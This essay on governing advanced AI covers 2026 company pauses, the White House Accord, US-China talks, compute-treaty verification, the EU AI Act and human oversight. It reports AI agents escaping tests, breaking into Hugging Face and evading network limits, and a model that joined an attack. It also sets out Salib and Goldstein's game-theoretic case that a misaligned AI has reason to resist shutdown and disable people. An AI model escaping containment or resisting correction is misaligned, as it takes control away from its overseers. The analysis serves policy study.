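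That summer, two companies paused some of their work without waiting for anyone else. After its agents broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI put a two-week pause on some of the training that prepares its latest models for release, and it kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic halted outside tests of its models' hacking abilities and paused some riskier training for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). In September, after an agent slipped past network restrictions, OpenAI announced a wider pause covering its most capable models. It also shelved a release planned for October, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

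In the simple game neither company should have paused. They probably did so because each had just had an incident, and running the same systems again without better controls could have brought lawsuits, lost customers and investigations. Such risks can make a company stop for a few weeks whatever its rivals do, but they are weak evidence that it would stop for a year while others carried on. OpenAI began releasing its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September, six days after the large training run restarted.

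Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, after a letter called "Pacing the Frontier" had appeared in July. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators working inside AI companies, industry-wide coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to bringing in outside evaluators, and Sam Altman, head of OpenAI, pledged to match it. Musk posted "Dario is right", according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together.

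Outside evaluators could make an agreement easier to keep if they can report what they see to people outside the company. Rivals would then not have to rely on each other's promises. Coordinating the pace of development is much harder, and one large company that refuses can undermine the effort. Competitors that agree to hold back products may also break competition law. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the US Federal Trade Commission, shares LeCun and Ng's worry about companies using safety concerns to shut out competitors, according to Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026).

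### The White House Accord

On 29 September President Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a voluntary, single-page document. The companies promised four layers of control:

1. internal controls that monitor models during training and use, and keep them from hacking or entering systems in unintended ways;
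2. an internal team that checks whether those controls work and fixes problems;
3. an outside auditor that makes its own assessment;
4. an independent committee of the board that reviews the audits and enforces repairs.

Trump called the Accord "morally binding". Baker Botts notes that it has no formal means of enforcement and does not appear to cover the rest of the industry. In the game, *F* is therefore close to zero apart from damage to a company's reputation, and *d* depends on an auditor the company itself hires. None of the four layers limits how fast a company may train more powerful models, so the Accord could make the race safer without slowing it.

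The administration followed it in October by setting up a Super Intelligence Force of senior officials to report on AI's risks and opportunities within 120 days. The force first met late that month. On 3 December officials met the signatories, which CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026) lists as SpaceX, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Anthropic. The companies agreed to form the internal teams and hire the auditors by 31 December, and to have minimum standards for their controls by 31 January 2027. The board committees "will aim" to meet by the January date. The deadlines are a modest improvement, because journalists and rivals can check more easily whether a company has an auditor than whether it has behaved responsibly.

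### Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first dialogue on AI in September, as part of trade talks, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (2026). Later that month, during President Xi Jinping's visit to Washington, the two governments agreed to continue the dialogue and set up a channel to communicate about AI incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both official texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence" and the Chinese one to AI.

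An incident hotline can be useful even to governments that have no intention of slowing AI development. Suppose AI agents from an American company broke into a Chinese power station. Christopher LaRoche, a researcher quoted in The Straits Times' *What to expect from US-China AI safety talks*, points out that it is unclear how Washington would assure Beijing that the attack was not deliberate. A working hotline would reduce the danger of retaliation for an accident. But the agreement does not specify what counts as an incident or who would answer the hotline.

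Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed to keep people involved in any military decision that uses AI and not to let AI take major military action by itself, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI* reports that no written statement from the talks includes this agreement. In the Chinese account, Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026), Xi called more generally on the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and ensure that AI always remains under human control.

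Bessent argued that competition would not affect the understanding, and he has a point, since neither country gains from a war that software started. But the agreement may be harder to keep than it seems. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, a think tank, told VOA that China's army has sought to use AI to decide faster than its adversaries, and that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations. If one side's officers take ten minutes to approve a strike and the other side's machine takes ten seconds, the careful side may feel that it alone is holding back. Each government would then want to know what the other was doing, but TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither has explained how anyone would monitor compliance.

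The rivalry over chips continued throughout. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the US Commerce Department restricted Chinese companies' ability to rent advanced chips abroad. Gulf News' *China warns US against imposing a 'technological iron curtain' through export curbs* reports that China's foreign ministry complained of a "technological iron curtain" on 4 December. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that Trump told Fox News he and Xi both wanted AI regulations. But Trump has also rejected "any form of globalist regulation".

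The two sides scheduled their next AI dialogue for 27 November, according to UDN's *中美人工智慧對話 登場*, and Trump and Xi planned to meet again in Miami in mid-December. Kyle Chan of the Brookings Institution told The Straits Times that Trump's confidence in America's lead makes him freer to approve such talks, but that an AI arms control treaty is very unlikely for the foreseeable future. The talks so far may raise each side's estimate of *p* a little, but they have added almost nothing to *d* or *F*.

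### What inspectors could check

Verification means checking that parties do what they promised, using inspections or technical methods. It is more practical for AI than for most software because training a leading system takes thousands of expensive, specialised chips.

Counting those chips is the simplest check. Few factories can make the most advanced ones, so inspectors could start from production records, follow each chip to its buyer and visit the data centre to confirm it is still there. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) recommends tracking chips this way rather than relying on searches for secret data centres, which would be hard to find.

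The largest AI data centres are hard to hide because they draw hundreds of megawatts, but smaller sites are harder to detect from their electricity use. A site with 1,000 of Nvidia's widely used H100 chips needs only about 1.4 megawatts with cooling, roughly as much as a thousand American homes. If each chip did 500 trillion useful calculations a second, the site could match the computing used to train DeepSeek-R1, a capable Chinese model from early 2025, in about three months.

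Inspectors who know where the chips are also need to know what the chips are being used for. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) describes six layers of checks, including three that rely on hardware. Functions built into the chips could record how their owners use them. This would reveal the most, but countries might have to replace chips that are not secure enough. Devices attached to the cables between chips could intercept the data and check it against what the owner has declared. Sensors could measure power use and other physical signs, which inspectors would compare with the declared work. Engineers could add the cable devices or the sensors to existing chips, though the sensors still pose unsolved technical problems.

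Inspectors could also check training records. Suppose a company divides its record of a training run into 1,000 segments, and 50 of them are false. Inspectors could repeat randomly chosen segments on chips they trust and compare the results. Repeating 20 would expose at least one false segment nearly two-thirds of the time, and repeating 60 would do so about 96% of the time. This gives a high *d* for modest effort, but only for training that the company declared.

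Undeclared chips are a serious gap. Gulf News reports that Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, told Congress on 3 December that he believed people were smuggling computers containing the company's chips, whose export to China the United States has restricted since 2022. Chinese companies are also turning to domestic chips. Alibaba is training its next main model on them, and DeepSeek is reportedly using Huawei's. American export controls thus encourage a second supply chain, which foreign inspectors could trace only with the Chinese government's help.

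A cheater could also spread training across many small sites, or find better algorithms that need fewer chips. Inspectors may struggle to tell training from ordinary use, because in some modern training the model mostly produces answers, as it does in ordinary use, and is rewarded for the good ones. A country with very capable AI could use it to defeat the checks, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that resisting such an adversary may be very difficult.

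Governments could begin counting chips and visiting sites with existing methods. The devices that would show what a chip is doing are much less mature, and researchers would have to start developing some of them well before a treaty needed them. An agreement signed in 2027 would therefore depend heavily on on-site inspectors.

### A treaty with numbers in it

Scher and his colleagues at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that considers superintelligence an extinction risk, have drafted a full treaty. It would postpone superintelligence, possibly for decades, until developers could build it safely. Its main limits are on the total number of calculations in a training run, measured in floating-point operations (FLOP).

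| Size of training run | Rule in MIRI's draft |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² FLOP | No approval or monitoring |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ FLOP | Needs approval, and authorities monitor it |
| Above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |

The ban would start below the scale of models that companies have already released. Scher and colleagues estimate that training DeepSeek-R1 took about 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP, so people could keep using it, but nobody could train another model with that much compute. They chose a low limit because nobody knows what scale is dangerous.

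Nobody could keep more than 16 H100s, or the equivalent, outside monitored sites. At the speed assumed above, 16 chips would take about four years to reach 10²⁴ FLOP, so the rule would protect the ban well. But they would reach 10²² FLOP in about two weeks, so someone could still do many smaller runs without approval.

The United States and China would lead the agreement through an executive council, which could later admit other powers. Both would keep the right to verify compliance for themselves. Scher and colleagues estimate that a pause by the United States alone would gain about six months before a Chinese company caught up, and a pause by only the two countries perhaps a couple of years. They therefore want every country to join, and would offer access to AI infrastructure as an incentive. Countries that refused or cheated would face export controls on chips and chip-making equipment,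 economic sanctions and visa bans. If those failed, the coalition would disrupt the country's AI project.

These penalties could deter a small country, but they are less of a threat to the two leading countries, the United States and China. Sanctions strong enough to make either comply would be expensive to impose, and disrupting a project in a nuclear-armed state could start a war. The main penalty for either would be that the other resumed racing. In the game, that would reduce the cheat's later pay-offs from 3 to 1, which is enough to deter cheating unless the cheat expects to gain a decisive lead before the other side finds out. So early detection matters more to this treaty than the size of any fine.

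MIRI's limits on computing would also go out of date. If better methods halved the computing needed for a given result each year, then after five years a run at the legal maximum would achieve what takes 32 times as much computing today. The draft therefore restricts research on more efficient AI, and on anything that would undermine verification. These restrictions are the hardest part to enforce because ideas are easy to hide. Inspectors would have to rely on interviews and whistleblowers, and governments would need considerable power over what scientists may study.

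That power is a problem for an agreement meant to prevent domination. Two governments would set the limits for everyone, much like the strong authority Hobbes favoured, and a citizen of Brazil or Nigeria would have no obvious way to contest those limits. Scher and colleagues accept that their plan creates some risk of authoritarian rule, but they think the present course creates more. They favour a small council because it can act quickly. Letting other members vote every few years on whether to renew the limits would make the council more accountable and might not slow it down much.

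They also concede that the treaty would mean giving up useful AI, ending America's lead, imposing costs on industry and possibly leaking secrets to inspectors. They answer that many experts put the risk of extinction near 10%, and that governments routinely take strict precautions against far smaller dangers. The argument is strong for anyone who accepts that estimate and expects the treaty to reduce the risk a good deal. Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect ordinary safeguards to keep AI under control, would see large sacrifices for little gain.

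Scher and colleagues set out stages that would lead from current policy to the full treaty, and they do not claim that governments are ready to sign it. Some politicians already want the treaty's central rule. VOA reports that in November the Democratic congresswoman Yassamin Ansari called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence.

### Two weapons treaties

Governments have banned whole classes of weapons both with and without inspections. The Biological Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in 1972, prohibits making or stockpiling germ weapons but does not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union helped sponsor the treaty, then secretly expanded its own programme, which eventually employed tens of thousands of people. Many worked for Biopreparat, which posed as a civilian producer of medicines and vaccines. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant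 in the city of Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed bad meat, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted the truth only in 1992.

The United States had ended its own germ weapons programme in 1969. Yet Ken Alibek, a senior Biopreparat official who left for America in 1992, later wrote that he had believed the Americans were cheating too. The game predicts that a country will cheat, as the Soviet Union did, when there is little trust, almost no chance of detection and no set penalty.

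The Chemical Weapons Convention, which took effect in 1997, requires members to declare their stocks and open certain chemical factories to inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons. Any member can also demand a search of a suspicious site at short notice. In 2023 the organisation confirmed that members had destroyed all the stocks they had declared, more than 72,000 tonnes.

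Inspectors did less well with stocks that members concealed. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but the organisation's investigators concluded that its air force later used sarin and chlorine. Russia finished destroying its declared stocks in 2017, and a year later attackers in Salisbury, England, used Novichok, a nerve agent developed in the Soviet Union. No member used its right to demand a search in the convention's first 25 years.

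Factors other than inspections could also explain why the biological and chemical weapons treaties had different results. Governments signed the chemical weapons treaty after the Cold War, and a factory that fills shells with nerve gas is harder to disguise than a laboratory that grows bacteria. Still, the Soviet biological weapons programme lasted two decades under a treaty without inspectors, while the largest declared chemical stocks have been destroyed.

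The comparison with AI fails in several ways. Most armies had found germs and gas unreliable and lost little by giving them up, but AI is profitable, helps to find drugs and has conventional military uses, so the temptation to cheat is larger. A destroyed shell is gone for good, but an AI model can be copied onto a portable drive, and inspectors can't be sure they have found every copy. A hidden AI could also improve itself and act on its own, which nerve gas can't do. The world survived learning about the Soviet programme 20 years late, but it might not survive learning about a secret superintelligence that late.

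AI should be easier to control than germs in one respect. Anyone with a modest laboratory can grow bacteria, but only a few factories make the most advanced chips, and training a leading AI system takes thousands of them. A treaty could track these chips much as the Chemical Weapons Convention tracks the ingredients of nerve gas. But if a few dozen chips became enough, a limit on training would be about as hard to verify as the ban on germ weapons.

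## Can law and human oversight keep machines subordinate?

Governments that signed a treaty on AI would still need laws to bind the companies that build AI systems and the hospitals, banks and police forces that use them. The European Union already has such a law. It relies partly on human oversight, meaning that a person has the authority and practical ability to understand, override or stop an AI system. Existing laws in American states rely more on requiring developers to publish safety plans and report accidents.

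| Law | Whom it binds | What triggers it | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, human oversight (from December 2027 or August 2028) | Makers and users of high-risk systems | Selling or using AI in a listed field, such as hiring or policing, or in certain regulated products | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models (enforceable since August 2026) | Companies that offer these models in the EU | Offering a model, with extra duties if it poses systemic risk | €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher |
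| Illinois SB 315 (from January 2027, with audits from January 2028) | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP; the heaviest duties apply only above $500 million in annual revenue | Developing, deploying or operating such a model in Illinois | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| New York RAISE Act (from January 2027) | The same developers as in Illinois | Developing, deploying or operating such a model in New York | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
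| Council of Europe convention (not in force at the end of 2025) | Countries that ratify it | Use of AI by public bodies, or by companies acting for them | None |

### The overseer in European law

The AI Act counts a system as high-risk if people use it in certain fields, including employment, education, credit, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. The National Law Review notes that it also covers AI built into products such as medical devices. Under the European Commission's *Article 14*, makers must design these systems so that their overseers can

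1. understand what the system can and cannot do, and monitor it for faults;
2. stay aware that people tend to rely on such systems too much;
3. interpret its output correctly;
4. disregard, override or reverse that output, or decide not to use the system at all;
5. halt it in a safe state, with a stop button or something similar.

The rule is stricter for systems that identify people at a distance, for instance by their faces. Two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But EU or national lawmakers can waive this check for police and border guards if they consider it disproportionate, even though these officials' mistakes can get someone detained.

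None of these duties applies yet. Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules* reports that they were due to start on 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus, took effect on 27 July and postponed them to 2 December 2027, or 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. National authorities will enforce most of them, according to *EU AI Act penalties enforcement*, but each country decides whether and how much to fine its own public bodies, so a welfare agency whose overseers had no real power might not be fined.

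The Act also exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes, so it would not restrain a president with an automated army. Article 14 gives its powers to the overseer, who usually works for the organisation using the system, and gives none to the man whose benefits stop. A separate article entitles people to an explanation of some high-risk decisions, but Maas's dictator could also provide such an explanation.

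### When a model escapes from a test

The EU has gone further with general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, which can do many different tasks. All providers must document how their models work and summarise the training data. Providers of the most advanced models must also address risks of large-scale harm, including loss of control, according to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026). The Act presumes a model is in this group if training it took more than 10²⁵ floating-point operations.

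Since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models itself and require companies to fix problems, as Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) explains. These powers cover any company that offers a model in the EU, wherever it is based. Under the European Commission's *Article 101*, the Commission can fine a company for refusing access to a model. The company can respond to the findings before it is fined, and the EU's Court of Justice can cancel, reduce or increase the fine. The Commission's power is therefore large but not arbitrary in Pettit's sense, at least towards the companies.

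The Commission's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information within a month. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* gives it as 29 August. Some of the requests were about security and outside testing, and others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data.

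In October the Commission also asked OpenAI and Anthropic about their agents' break-ins. Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported on 4 December, citing unnamed sources, that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings against both companies in December or January. The Commission confirmed only that it had sent questions and was assessing the answers.

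The companies may have a good defence, since most of the July agents ran on a model that OpenAI never intended to release, and some lawyers argue that the Act covers only models already on the market. Punto Informatico's *Commissione europea avvia indagine su Anthropic e OpenAI* quotes a Commission official who says the rules do not apply during testing, but do apply once a model gets out of its test and affects the EU market, as happened with Hugging Face. That reading is sensible, since an escaped model can do the same damage whether or not it is for sale, but it means the law starts to apply at about the moment the company loses control. According to Bloomberg's sources, the Commission could instead treat the incidents as failures to assess risk beforehand, which would be more useful.

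Enforcement also needs staff. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a Pour Demain report that found the office's planned staff and budget inadequate and recommended having at least 160 people supervising general-purpose models by 2030.

### Illinois, New York and a treaty

Governor JB Pritzker of Illinois signed SB 315 in July 2026. Like the laws in California and New York, it requires large developers to publish a plan for preventing catastrophes and to report serious incidents. Illinois also became the first state to require annual independent audits. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) explains that neither the auditor nor the developer may have a financial interest in the other, and that the developer cannot make the auditor's pay depend on the result. The developer must publish the audit report,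 with redactions. The companies that signed the White House Accord also promised outside audits, but only voluntarily.

New York's RAISE Act has no such requirement. Like Illinois's law, it sets a 72-hour deadline for reporting an incident, while California allows 15 days. Illinois took its whistleblower protections from California, and DLA Piper (2026) notes that New York's law has none.

The definition of an incident is narrower than the public might expect. In Illinois, a developer's loss of control over a model counts if it causes death or injury, and nobody was hurt in July. A model that deceives its developer to get around controls also counts, but only if the deception shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe, defined as more than 50 people dead or seriously injured or over $1 billion in damage. OpenAI's lawyers could plausibly have argued that the Hugging Face attack did not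 qualify.

The fines are small as well. A developer with annual revenue of $20 billion earns $1 million every 26 minutes, while the EU could fine the same company $600 million. Only the state's attorney general can sue under the Act, so an injured resident cannot enforce it directly. The law will probably work mainly by making developers disclose information. Lawmakers estimate that the three states make up roughly 40% of the American AI market, according to Dougherty (2026), so leaving them would cost a developer far more than complying.

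The Council of Europe, a human rights organisation separate from the EU, has written the first binding international treaty on AI. Its Framework Convention opened for signature in September 2024. Signatories include the United States, Britain, Canada, Japan and the EU. Countries that join must make sure that public bodies' use of AI respects human rights and democracy, and that people can get enough information to challenge decisions that seriously affect them. This comes closer to contestation than Article 14 does. But countries may choose how to deal with private companies, national security is exempt, and the treaty provides for no fines. It takes effect only after five ratifications, three of them from Council of Europe members, and had not reached that number by the end of 2025.

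### Overseers who agree with the machine

People who check a machine's advice often accept its wrong answers, a tendency researchers call automation bias. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues measured it in *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023). They asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system, and made 12 of the suggestions wrong.

| Radiologists' experience | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when it was wrong |
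|---|---|---|
| Least | 80% | 20% |
| Moderate | 81% | 25% |
| Most | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced radiologists misgraded more than half of the scans that came with a wrong suggestion. No patient's treatment depended on their answers, so they may have taken less care than usual. On the other hand, the system was wrong far more often than a hospital would tolerate, and radiologists overseeing a more reliable one would have fewer reminders to doubt it.

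Training is the usual remedy for automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues recruited 44 doctors in Pakistan who had all taken 20 hours of training on AI, including how to judge its output critically. The doctors diagnosed six written cases with advice from ChatGPT. Half of them got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases. They scored 73% on average, while the doctors whose advice had no deliberate errors scored 85%. The study had no untrained group, so it can't show how much the training helped. But it shows that knowing about automation bias is not enough to prevent it, and the second item in Article 14's list requires only awareness.

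There is some evidence that human oversight works, although *The EU AI Act looks to implement human oversight*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that there is none. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) studied staff who screen reports of child abuse and neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania. The staff did not know that a technical fault had caused their software to show some wrong risk scores, yet they were less likely to follow its recommendation when the score was wrong. They had the caller's account and the county's records, so they could form a view of the family without the score. The radiologists also had the scan, but they saw the machine's answer alongside it.

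A broader review of 106 experiments is less encouraging about accuracy. In *When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful*, Michelle Vaccaro and colleagues (2024) found that, on average, people working with AI did worse than whichever of the two was better alone. Working together tended to help when people were better than the AI and hurt when the AI was better.

As AI systems improve, human checks may make a growing share of ordinary decisions slightly worse. This is a serious objection to requiring human approval for every decision, but a weaker one to preserving people's ability to intervene. The main reason to keep an override is that the aims of a powerful system or its owner might be wrong, even if the system scores well on average.

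### Blame, skill and time

In March 2018 a self-driving car that Uber was testing killed Elaine Herzberg as she crossed a road in Tempe, Arizona. Investigators found that the software had detected her 5.6 seconds before the impact but never correctly predicted her path. Uber had disabled the car's factory-fitted emergency braking for times when Uber's software was driving. Rafaela Vasquez, the safety driver, had been looking at her phone. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable but charged Vasquez, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation.

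The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a moral crumple zone. The overseer takes the blame and protects the company, much as the front of a car crumples and protects the people inside. Vasquez is an imperfect example because she could have braked, but Uber had assigned her to watch for hours a system that seldom needed her, which people do badly. An overseer with no working brake could still have taken the blame, since her presence would have made it look as if someone was in charge.

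Ben Green found the same problem in government. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022) examines 41 such policies and concludes that people mostly cannot provide the oversight the policies require. Worse, the promise of oversight can make it easier for an agency to adopt a bad system. Green proposes that agencies show that a system is suitable, and that the proposed oversight works, before using the system.

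Overseers can also lose the skill they need. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres in Poland where doctors had begun using AI to spot growths in the bowel. Doctors working without AI found at least one precancerous growth in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies in the three months before the system arrived, and in 22.4% of 648 in the three months after. The study did not assign patients at random, so a change in the patients or the workload could explain part of the fall. If lost skill explains most of it, doctors' skills can fade within months of starting to use AI.

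A hospital that refused AI to preserve its doctors' skills would also put patients at risk. In the MASAI trial of more than 100,000 Swedish women, radiologists with AI support found 29% more breast cancers than those without it, and did 44% fewer scan readings. It would make more sense to use AI and have doctors practise regularly without it.

Time may become the hardest limit on human oversight. The July agents exchanged 70,000 messages and files in under a week. One person spending 30 seconds on each would need more than 14 working weeks to read them. OpenAI could hire more readers, but it could also add more agents at much lower cost.

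### One nurse and 30 drug pumps

Human oversight is real when the overseer understands what the system is doing, has the time to judge it and the authority to stop it, can get the work done another way, and will not suffer for stopping it. Suppose one nurse works a ten-hour night shift overseeing an AI system that controls the drug pumps on a ward with 30 patients, and the system makes 240 changes during that shift.

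The nurse needs about three minutes to check a change, so checking them all would take 12 hours. The hospital could let the system make small changes within limits set by a doctor and send her only the 20 largest, which she could check in an hour. But then the system would largely decide what she sees. Checking ten more chosen at random would take another half hour and give her a chance of noticing a fault in the small ones.

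She needs to see the readings behind each change and know which patients the system handles badly, perhaps because its makers had little data on people with kidney disease, but she doesn't need to understand how the software works internally. For the random checks, before seeing the system's answer, she could write down the dose she would give, which would make her less like the radiologists and more like the staff in Allegheny County.

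Authority means that she can stop a pump without ringing a manager first. A patient can usually do without a painkiller for a few minutes, but stopping a drug that keeps up blood pressure can kill. So Article 14's "safe state" can't simply mean off. Enough staff must be on call to take over, and they must have set the pumps by hand recently. One shift a month without the system would keep them in practice.

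The last condition is the easiest for managers to overlook. If a patient gets worse after the nurse stops the system, she faces an inquiry, but if a patient gets worse while it is running, the hospital blames the software. The safest course for her is then to approve everything, even if that harms patients. The hospital could review both kinds of decision the same way and promise not to discipline anyone who stops the system in good faith.

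Article 14 covers understanding and authority fairly well, but it sets no minimum time for a decision, does not require the hospital to keep staff who could take over, and does not protect the nurse who presses the button. A hospital could therefore comply and still leave her with an override that exists mostly on paper, as Rost warned of superintelligence.

A ward that met every condition might later stop meeting them. Rost describes three ways a capable system's role could grow beyond its original limits, and each could happen here. Managers pleased with the system's dosing might ask it to handle admissions too. During an epidemic, they might put it in charge of staffing as an emergency measure and never reverse the decision. And since dosing, admissions and staffing affect one another, it would be hard to say where the system's job ended. Every step could be lawful and sensible, but after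 several, pressing the nurse's stop button would shut down the hospital. A rule that each extension requires a new test of whether staff can still take over would slow this expansion.

### Liability

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm without an official having to check every ward. The EU's revised Product Liability Directive covers software, including AI, sold from 9 December 2026. Under it, someone injured by a defective product does not have to prove that the maker was careless. If a defect in the pumps' software caused a patient to receive a fatal dose, the family could claim against the software's maker even if it had followed normal practice.

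The main objection to liability is that it works poorly for the largest harms. A developer worth $50 billion that caused $500 billion of damage could pay for only a tenth of it, so it would have too little reason to avoid the risk. Compulsory insurance would help, because insurers would charge more for dangerous practices, but few could cover a loss that large. If a company or its machines gained control of the state, no court could make anyone pay damages.

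Legislators can also remove liability. The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Act* (2026), a bill introduced in February 2026, would shield a developer from liability for critical harms that it did not cause intentionally or recklessly, as long as it had published a safety plan and a report. A company could then write an honest plan, carry it out carelessly, and leave the victims to bear the losses. Supporters could still say that the shield rewards openness.

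### Independent auditors

An auditor can find a problem before anyone is hurt, and can look at material that a company would never publish. Illinois entitles auditors to see everything reasonably necessary, including the unredacted safety plan. But the developer still chooses and pays the auditor. In 2000, Arthur Andersen earned $25 million for auditing the energy company Enron and $27 million for other work. It missed or tolerated the accounting fraud that destroyed both firms. Illinois forbids financial interests between auditor and developer, but an auditor that wants next year's contract still has a reason to be lenient.

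A public body could assign the auditors and pay them from a levy on developers. This would be a modest step, since Illinois already plans to charge large developers for the cost of running the law. DLA Piper describes a federal proposal for the government to license and oversee the auditors, and Virginia has ordered a study of a similar scheme. These measures would make auditors more independent but would not create more of them. Latham & Watkins expects a shortage, because few financial auditors understand AI safety and few AI safety researchers have auditing experience.

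The audit is also limited to checking whether the developer has substantially complied with the Act, which mostly means following its own safety plan. A company could set itself easy targets and pass every year. To prevent this, regulators would need the power to reject a weak plan or set minimum standards of their own.

### Using AI to supervise AI

No group of people could read everything that thousands of agents write, so developers use other AI systems to watch them and alert staff to suspicious conduct. This is the best available way to deal with the shortage of time. The main objection is that the supervising AI may have the same faults as the systems it watches, or may side with them. METR faced this problem when it used GPT-5.6 Sol to study an attack that the same model had joined. A supervising AI from another developer, with different training, would be less likely to share a fault,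 though nobody yet knows how much less.

Even an honest supervisor leaves people with difficult work. Suppose 50 out of 50,000 agents are misbehaving, and the supervisor catches 90% of them but also flags 1% of the well-behaved agents. It will report 45 real cases and about 500 false ones, so only one alert in 12 will be real. Staff could pause every flagged agent until someone had checked it, which would be safe but would interrupt a lot of honest work. If managers complained about the interruptions, the staff would be in the same position as the nurse.

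## Could AI systems themselves be parties to the agreement?

Treaties bind governments, and laws such as the AI Act bind companies and hospitals. None of them includes a promise to or from an AI system. In law an AI system is property, like other software. It can't own anything, sign a contract or go to court, and its owner may alter or delete it at will.

A legislature could make an AI system a legal person, which is anything that can hold rights and duties in its own name. Companies are already legal persons, and the Whanganui River in New Zealand became one in 2017 without anyone having to show that it was conscious.

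### A prisoner's dilemma with the machine

Legal scholar Peter Salib and philosopher Simon Goldstein argue in *AI Rights for Human Safety* (Virginia Law Review, 2026) that giving AI systems some rights would make people safer. Their argument concerns systems of roughly human ability whose goals differ from what people want, and which people could defeat only with heavy losses.

Suppose the goals of such a system overlap with its owner's by 40%. The owner would gain by replacing it with one whose goals overlap by 80%, and the police and courts would support the owner's right to do so. Like Russell's coffee-fetching robot, the system has a reason to resist being switched off. Since governments would side with the owner, it also has a reason to disable people in general. Salib and Goldstein call this situation the state of nature and give it these pay-offs:

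| | People attack | People leave the AI alone |
|---|---|---|
| AI attacks | AI 1,000, people 1,000 | AI 5,000, people 0 |
| AI leaves people alone | AI 0, people 5,000 | AI 3,000, people 3,000 |

People attack by switching the AI off, retraining it or taking total control of it. The AI attacks by permanently stopping people from pursuing their own aims. If people attack, the AI gets 1,000 by attacking and nothing by holding back. If people hold back, the AI gets 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back. People face the same choice, so both sides attack and end up with 1,000 each, as in the game between two developers who face no penalty for racing. Threatening to punish the AI doesn't change this, because it already expects to be deleted.

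Salib and Goldstein chose these pay-offs and acknowledge that others would produce a different game. They picked the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape. The table therefore shows what a remedy would have to overcome, but it can't be used to estimate how likely such a conflict is.

### Why a right not to be harmed is too little

Animal advocates often start by asking for protection from cruelty. The equivalent for an AI system would be a right not to be deleted or needlessly reprogrammed. Its owner could still make it work all day on the owner's projects.

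Salib and Goldstein model this right as a legal penalty that makes people treat an obedient AI better. If people exploit the AI and it obeys, it now gets 1,500 and they get 3,500. The AI would get only 1,000 by fighting, and people would get only 3,000 by leaving it alone, so the result is peace. But people have to keep exploiting the AI to stay safe, because it could get 5,000 by attacking if they left it alone.

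This peace also depends heavily on the numbers. It works only if a one-sided attack is worth more than 4,000, because the AI needs more than 1,000 to obey and people must keep more than 3,000. If the attack is worth 3,999, the original game is still a prisoner's dilemma, but no such right can solve it.

The AI would also have to believe that the right would last. People lose as much as the AI gains from its protection, so they would always be tempted to revoke the right, especially if they saw the AI growing stronger and thought this was their last chance to defeat it. If the AI expected them to revoke it, the AI would have as much reason to attack as before.

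### Many small trades

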